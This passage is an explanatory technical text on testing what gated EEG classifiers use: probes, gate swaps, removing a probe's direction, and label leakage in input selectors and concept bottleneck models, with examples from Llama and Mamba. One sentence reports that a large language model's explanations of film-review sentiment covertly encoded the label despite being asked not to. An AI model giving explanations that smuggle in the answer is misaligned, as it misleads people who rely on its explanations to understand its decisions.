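In the EEG network, the time expert still receives the patient's own time summary during a channel-gate swap, so it may keep the answer correct. Swapping both sets of gates would reduce this problem. If swapping both still has no effect, the features themselves may carry the diagnosis, or the class difference in the gates may cancel out before it reaches z, as in the earlier toy network with cancelling features.

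Even a clear effect might reflect age rather than disease. Swapping gates between people of similar age would help rule this out. The effect could also come from how open the gates are overall. Rescaling the donor's gates to match the recipient's average would test whether the pattern across channels also matters.

### Removing the probe's direction

The most specific intervention changes only the part of the gate vector that the probe uses. Let u be the standardised gates and w the probe's weights. The edited gates are

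u′ = u − (w·u/‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With w = (2, −1) and u = (1.5, 0.5), w·u is 2.5 and ‖w‖² is 5, so half of w comes off and u′ is (0.5, 1.0). The probe's weighted sum is now 0, as it would be for any other example after the same edit. The analyst converts u′ back to ordinary gate values, limits them to the range from 0 to 1, and runs the rest of the network.

Standardising makes the edit move each gate in proportion to its usual spread as well as its weight. Without it, the huge raw weights of gates that barely vary could push those gates far outside their normal range.

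Removing w once may leave class information behind. In the earlier example with weights of 1 and −1, where the second gate held only noise, removing the probe's direction leaves half the signal in each gate, and a new probe could find it. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the removal. With two classes, one can instead remove the difference between the class averages, which in this example is (1, 0). The averages are then equal, so logistic regression can't use the gates to predict the class.

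The choice of direction also affects whether the edit works. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights predicted their target well but failed when used for interventions. Because of sampling noise, even a direction the network doesn't use will correlate slightly with the target, and an unpenalised probe can fit that correlation. Penalised probes, chosen by how well the interventions worked, mostly passed the test. They pointed in directions along which the network's values varied a lot.

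Jalal-Kamali used the difference between averages to test whether Llama relied on the information his probe had found about clarifying questions. He calculated this direction from 50 of the prompts and removed it while the model answered the other 50. He removed it at all 80 layers so that later layers couldn't restore it. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9. When he swapped the two halves, it fell from 23 to 5.

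Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of most answers. The behaviour therefore depended on the probe's direction in particular. Removing that direction didn't eliminate the behaviour completely, so other information must also have contributed.

If removing the probe's direction from the gates changes the network's scores more than removing random directions does, that is evidence that the classifier uses it. The random directions should account for about as much variation in the gates as the probe's direction, since removing directions with less variation would tend to change the scores less anyway. Repeated removal can also destroy much of the gate vector, which has only 58 entries, as happened in tests of grammatical relations in BERT. If the change is no larger than for random directions, the classifier probably doesn't use the linear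 class difference in the gates, unless another path through the network makes up for its removal. The classifier could still use a nonlinear difference, such as the correlations between gates in the Alzheimer's networks.

The analyst can also change the information to the value for the other class instead of removing it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applied this idea to grammar in language models. For gates, the analyst adds the difference between the class averages to a control's gates and checks whether the network's prediction moves towards "disease". Jalal-Kamali pushed Llama's hidden states along his direction by varying amounts. The share of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0% at the strongest negative push to 86% at the strongest positive one, compared with 40% without a push.

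### Probes and swaps together in Mamba

Yarden and colleagues combined probes with gate swaps to find out why Mamba models are poor at looking things up. In their phone-number task, the prompt gives the name before the list, so in principle the model could store the matching number and ignore the rest. Adding the word "target" just before the correct entry more than doubled the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter model on long lists.

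At every layer, they trained two linear probes to distinguish the correct entry from the others, one on the representation of each phone number's last digit and the other on the gates at that digit. The representation probe succeeded within one or two layers with the extra word, but needed nearly ten to reach its best performance without it. The gate probe lagged behind in both versions. It began to improve at about the layer where relevance first appeared in the representation, and kept improving for roughly ten more layers.

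The probes alone couldn't show that late gates cause wrong answers. Yarden and colleagues therefore recorded the gates at the ten digits of the correct number in the marked prompt and inserted them into a run on the unmarked one. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt. The reverse swap reduced accuracy on the marked prompt to the level of the unmarked one. Multiplying the ten digits' gates by a large enough constant gave nearly perfect accuracy on the unmarked prompt, and multiplying them by a small one brought it close to zero.

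Although the swap covered only ten digits, it replaced about 72,000 values, because each digit has 128 gates in each of the model's 56 layers.

To find out which layers mattered, they repeated the swap in the first layer only, then in the first two, and so on. Most of the improvement came from the early and middle layers. In the earlier part of that range, the first probe could already identify the correct entry perfectly from the digit's representation, but the model didn't yet use that information to set the gates. They needed both tests to show this, because a probe on the representations would have missed the failure and a swap would not have shown that the information was already available.

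Replacing the representations instead of the gates gave a similar pattern across layers. That change also affects the other parts of Mamba's selection mechanism, so the similarity suggests that the gates were the main limitation.

The swaps are strong evidence that the gates control retrieval on this artificial task. But each swap replaced the entire gate vector, so the swaps don't show that the direction found by the gate probe is responsible. Removing only that direction from the marked prompt's gates would test this.

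The two prompts in the experiment differed by a single word, so the gates came from an almost identical input and fitted the content they were applied to. EEG studies lack this advantage because no patient has a second recording that differs only in the diagnosis. A swap of EEG gates therefore needs the comparison with donors from the same class.

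## When the choice of inputs gives away the label

If swapping or editing the gates changes the network's answers, the classifier uses class information in the gates. This can be a warning to someone who wants to explain a diagnosis by the channels the network selected, because the classifier may be getting the answer from which channels were selected, regardless of what they contain.

Take images of two classes, A and B, in which pixels 1 and 2 are always blank. A selector sees the whole image, works out the class, and opens pixel 1 for A or pixel 2 for B. A marker for "hidden" replaces every closed pixel, and the predictor (the network's own classifier) receives only the result:

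| Class | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | All other pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | blank | hidden | hidden |
| B | hidden | blank | hidden |

The predictor is right every time, and so is a probe on the gates. But a blank pixel looks the same in both classes, so citing pixel 1 as the reason for answering "A" explains nothing. This is label encoding in the selection, where the selector classifies the image and the predictor only decodes the selector's answer. Unlike data leakage, it doesn't depend on how the analyst split the data, and the score would be just as high on new images.

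### Colour words and single pixels

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call such selections degenerate. They took an existing rationale method, in which one network picks words from a beer review and another predicts from those words whether the rating was high. They penalised selections that covered more than 20% of the words or came in more than three pieces. The method then tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most reviews of a beer's appearance start with its colour, so these words are nearly always available as a code for the rating. Yu and colleagues treat this as a clue, but it isn't proof, because reviewers might prefer dark beers.

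Wang and colleagues use the same term for a gate vector that never changes. A gate probe scores at chance on such a vector but very well on one that encodes the label.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when a selector and a predictor are trained together, as in L2X and INVASE, the selector can encode the label in its choice of inputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single open pixel per image. The choice of one pixel out of 784 can convey up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues also proved that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many inputs as classes, opening at most one input is optimal under the training objective.

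To detect the code, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images with each pixel hidden at random with probability 0.5. The pattern of hidden pixels had nothing to do with the digit, so EVAL-X could learn only from the visible values. They then gave it each method's selections:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
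| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X, their proposed remedy, trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, and trains its selector to open a few inputs from which that predictor can do well. BASE-X uses the same optimisation but trains the two parts together, so the 30-point difference between REAL-X and BASE-X comes from how the predictor learned. Not every drop in the table is due to a code. INVASE seems to have trained poorly on so many pixels and opened mostly the same ones for every digit.

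The same thing happened in detecting an enlarged heart from chest X-rays. On a test set of 300 images, L2X fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X. For 50 X-rays, two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

### Inputs that count without being open

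Encoding can also make an important input look irrelevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging best predicts the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray might be more useful. A selector can choose the imaging for the first group and the X-ray for the second. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which input was chosen, without troponin ever appearing in the explanation.

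Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, prove a more general version for any input that affects the label only through the range it falls in, such as above or below zero. A selector that always opens this input can instead hide it whenever its value is below zero, and the predictor can interpret the "hidden" marker as "below zero". The predictions stay the same, but the selector opens fewer inputs. If each open input adds λ to the training loss and half the values are below zero, the loss falls by λ/2 on average. Minimizing the usual objective therefore favors a selector that hides an important input half the time.

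Their experiments came close to this figure. They generated data in which the sign of one input determined which of the others mattered. Over 20 runs, INVASE selected that input for about 51% of examples and L2X for about 58%, while REAL-X selected it every time. This input accounted for nearly all of INVASE's omissions on these tasks. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected these omissions by hand, the share of relevant inputs INVASE found rose from 83–90% to almost 100%.

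### A test of conditional independence

A gate probe can't distinguish a legitimate selection from one that encodes the label, because legitimate selections can also differ by class. If one disease shows up at the front of the head and another at the back, a good selector should open different channels for each. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing whether the selection adds information about the label beyond what the selected content shows.

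Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding by this extra predictive power, using conditional dependence. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, state the condition as an equation. Let S be the set of open inputs, x_S their values, y the label and M the selector's mask. The selection has no label leakage if

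p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, M = S)

for every selection that can occur. The left side covers everyone with those values, including people for whom the selector would have opened something else. The right side covers only those for whom it opened exactly S. If the two sides are equal, the label is independent of the mask given the selected content.

In their example, the label is the sum of two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the selector opens only the first. If the first input is 1, the sum is equally likely to be 1 or 2. But whenever the selector opens the first input alone, the sum is 2, so the selection leaks information about the label.

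Oosterhuis and colleagues define feature leakage in the same way, with the values of the hidden inputs in place of the label. They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the inputs it reveals.

This condition is hard to meet in diagnosis, because health often means the absence of signs. Suppose half of all recordings come from patients, each with abnormal spikes in exactly one of 58 channels. A selector opens the channel with the spikes, or channel 1 if there are none. If channel 1 has no spikes, its content alone leaves a 49.6% chance of disease, since the spikes could be in another channel. Knowing that the selector chose channel 1 reduces the chance to zero, because that choice implies that the 57 unopened channels have no spikes either.

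### Comparing two predictors

The equation suggests a practical test, comparing a predictor that uses only the selected content with one that can also use the mask. Leaving the mask out of the input isn't enough, because a predictor can infer it from which channels are hidden. Removing the channel names would remove too much information, since slow waves can mean different things in different places. The content predictor therefore has to learn from random masks, as EVAL-X does, while the second predictor learns from the selector's own masks. The difference between their log losses on new people estimates how much label information the selection adds.

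Using the second predictor on its own is a test known as ROAR. Jethani and colleagues explain that this test can't detect a code because the second predictor, when trained on the selector's masks, learns to decode them.

The table shows the results for four invented selectors, assuming two equally common classes and ideal predictors. The second selector opens a temporal channel with slow waves for every patient and an occipital channel with a strong alpha rhythm for every control, and neither pattern occurs in the other class. For the last selector, the label is the majority value of three independent yes-or-no inputs, and the selector opens one of the inputs that agree with the majority, chosen at random.

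| Selector | Probe on the mask | Content predictor: accuracy | Content predictor: log loss | Predictor that can use the mask: log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank pixel as a code | 100% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Slow waves or alpha rhythm | 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Channel with spikes, otherwise channel 1 | 99% | 100% | 0.49 bits | 0 bits |
| One input that agrees with the majority | 50% | 100% | 0.42 bits | 0 bits |

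Only the slow-wave selector passes. The probe scores it the same as the blank-pixel code, and scores the majority selector at chance even though that selector leaks label information.

The content predictor's accuracy isn't enough either. In the majority example, any one input agrees with the label 75% of the time, so choosing an input without regard to the label would give 75% accuracy. The selector reaches 100% by showing only inputs that point to the right answer. The content predictor predicts the label that the shown input points to, so it is always right, but with only 75% confidence, and the leak is therefore visible in the log loss.

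This kind of selection may explain a disagreement about REAL-X. Ellinson and colleagues describe it as free of leakage, but their test covered only one important input that a selector might hide. Oosterhuis and colleagues used a problem with ten yes-or-no inputs, for which they could estimate the lowest error possible without leakage for any number of open inputs. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had errors below that estimate. This is stronger evidence than the first test because it doesn't require guessing which code a selector might use. REAL-X's predictor never learns from the selector's masks, but its selector can still choose the most persuasive inputs.

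Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, EVAL-X and a third score, FRESH, don't reliably rank selections that avoid encoding above selections that encode. For instance, an encoding selector that opens fairly informative inputs can get a better EVAL-X score than a non-encoding one that opens uninformative inputs. Their own score, STRIPE-X, ranks the two kinds of selection correctly. They used it to test a large language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews, and found that the explanations encoded the label even though the prompt had asked for ones that didn't.

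With real data, the content predictor may do worse only because its task was harder. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ ways to open some of 58 channels, and training on random masks with half the channels open includes few selections of only three. The analyst can hide more channels during training, to leave open about as many as the selector usually does. As a control, the analyst can also give each person the mask of someone chosen at random, retrain the second predictor on these masks and compare the log losses again. These masks are unrelated to the label, so any remaining difference comes from the training.

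### Selectors that limit leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues also designed a selector, SUWR, that can't leak. It starts with every input hidden and reveals them in steps, basing each choice only on the values already revealed. It never hides an input again, so a value that is still hidden at the end can't have influenced the selection. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X for the same number of revealed inputs.

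The drawback is that the first choice can't depend on the data. An EEG version would read the same channel first for everyone, or a random one, and use that channel's signal to choose the next, so it couldn't go straight to the channel with the spikes. Each step also requires another pass through the selector, which adds a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

Hide&Seek lets the selector see every input but changes what the predictor receives. It replaces the hidden inputs with random values from the data, so there is no "hidden" marker for the predictor to decode. In the experiment where INVASE opened the important input about half the time, Hide&Seek opened it a median of 100% of the time. The median stayed above 99.4% when the inputs were strongly correlated, even though correlations could help a predictor recognise replaced values.

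Ellinson and colleagues claim that an idealised version cannot leak, provided each input is either fully open or fully replaced and the replacements follow the correct distribution given the open values. Their argument works if the set of open inputs is fixed in advance, but a selector chooses it from the data. With two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, a selector could open the first if it is 1, and otherwise open the second and replace the first with a random value. The predictor would then see a 0 in the first position only when the true value was 0. Random replacement weakens this leak but doesn't remove it. If the first input is the label, the predictor can be right 75% of the time, compared with 100% if a fixed marker replaced the hidden value.

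### Soft values in concept bottleneck models

Gates with values between 0 and 1 can carry information about the label even when they open the same inputs for every example. Researchers have measured a similar problem in concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts, such as "has stripes", and then predict the label from them.

Suppose half the animals in each of two classes have stripes, so the true concept, whether an animal has stripes, carries no information about its class. A model could still give striped animals a value of 0.9 in class A and 0.8 in class B, and plain animals 0.1 in class A and 0.2 in class B. Rounding these values always gives the correct concept, but the unrounded values identify the class. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says task leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about the label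 than the true concept does. In this example, the predicted concept carries 1 bit more.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on this excess, averaged over concepts. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. CEM and ProbCBM, which represent each concept more richly, scored 0.098 and 0.108. ECBM scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so the low score doesn't mean that its concepts explain its decisions. All four figures come from a single seed. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested another measure, mostly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate the information.

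Rounding doesn't prevent leakage for gates as it can for concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that "hard" models can't leak, because they learn the concepts separately from the task and then convert them to 0 or 1. Learning them separately relies on people having labelled the true value of each concept, and gates have no true values to label. The one-pixel code on MNIST shows that a selector trained with the predictor can leak the class through its choice of inputs alone.

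*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a test that is easier to adapt. It predicts the label from the concepts least related to it, then adds the others in order of relevance. If the predicted concepts predict the label better than the true ones, they must contain extra information. For gates, the analyst could add a dummy channel with the same features in every recording and retrain the gating layer. The dummy contains no evidence, so if its gate differs between patients and controls, the gating layer must be setting it with information from other channels.

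### What the EEG design prevents

The EEG network has no "hidden" marker, and a gate can affect the classifier only by multiplying features. The blank-pixel code therefore fails if blank pixels are zero. The network also averages over channels, so opening channel 1 instead of channel 2 makes a difference only if their features differ.

A gate that multiplies features can still encode the label if the features aren't zero. If a feature is 1 in every recording, it contains no evidence about the diagnosis, but a gate of 0.9 for patients and 0.1 for controls turns it into 0.9 or 0.1, which identifies the class. Features from a pretrained network often have averages well away from zero, so a gating layer could probably encode the label this way. With many channels, raising all the gates together could also reveal the class. On TUAB, the gates were about twice as high for correctly classified abnormal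 recordings as for normal ones in every region of the scalp. The abnormal recordings may have had more evidence to pass on, or the size of the summary itself may signal the class.

The information penalty is no safeguard either, since sending the label costs far less than it saves on the classification loss.

However, the penalty on open gates puts little pressure on the EEG network to encode the label in its choice of channels instead of passing on their useful content. L2X was limited to one pixel, whereas in the EEG network, at the default setting, opening every channel fully adds only 0.0005 to the loss compared with closing them all.

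How the gating layer computes its scores also matters, but the published formulas don't specify this. If it scores each channel from that channel's features alone, a gate can reflect evidence from other channels only if the backbone has already mixed it in. CodeBrain does model relations between channels, so closing one channel may not remove all the information that came from it.

In the two-class Alzheimer's networks, the probe scored 16 points higher than the classifier. A classifier that could decode the label from the selections should have scored about as well as the probe, so the selections probably weren't a fully successful code. A weaker code could still account for part of the classifier's accuracy.

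Wang and colleagues test whether the ranking of the gates is useful. They restore channels to a blank recording in order of their gates, remove them from the full recording in the same order, and compare the two resulting curves of the network's confidence in the correct class. On TUAB, high-gate channels helped more than low-gate ones, with an average gap of 0.066 between the curves. But the same network scores every altered recording, and its gating layer and classifier were trained together, so the classifier could still be using a code in which the choice of channels signals the label. A separate predictor trained on random sets of channels would not have learned that code.
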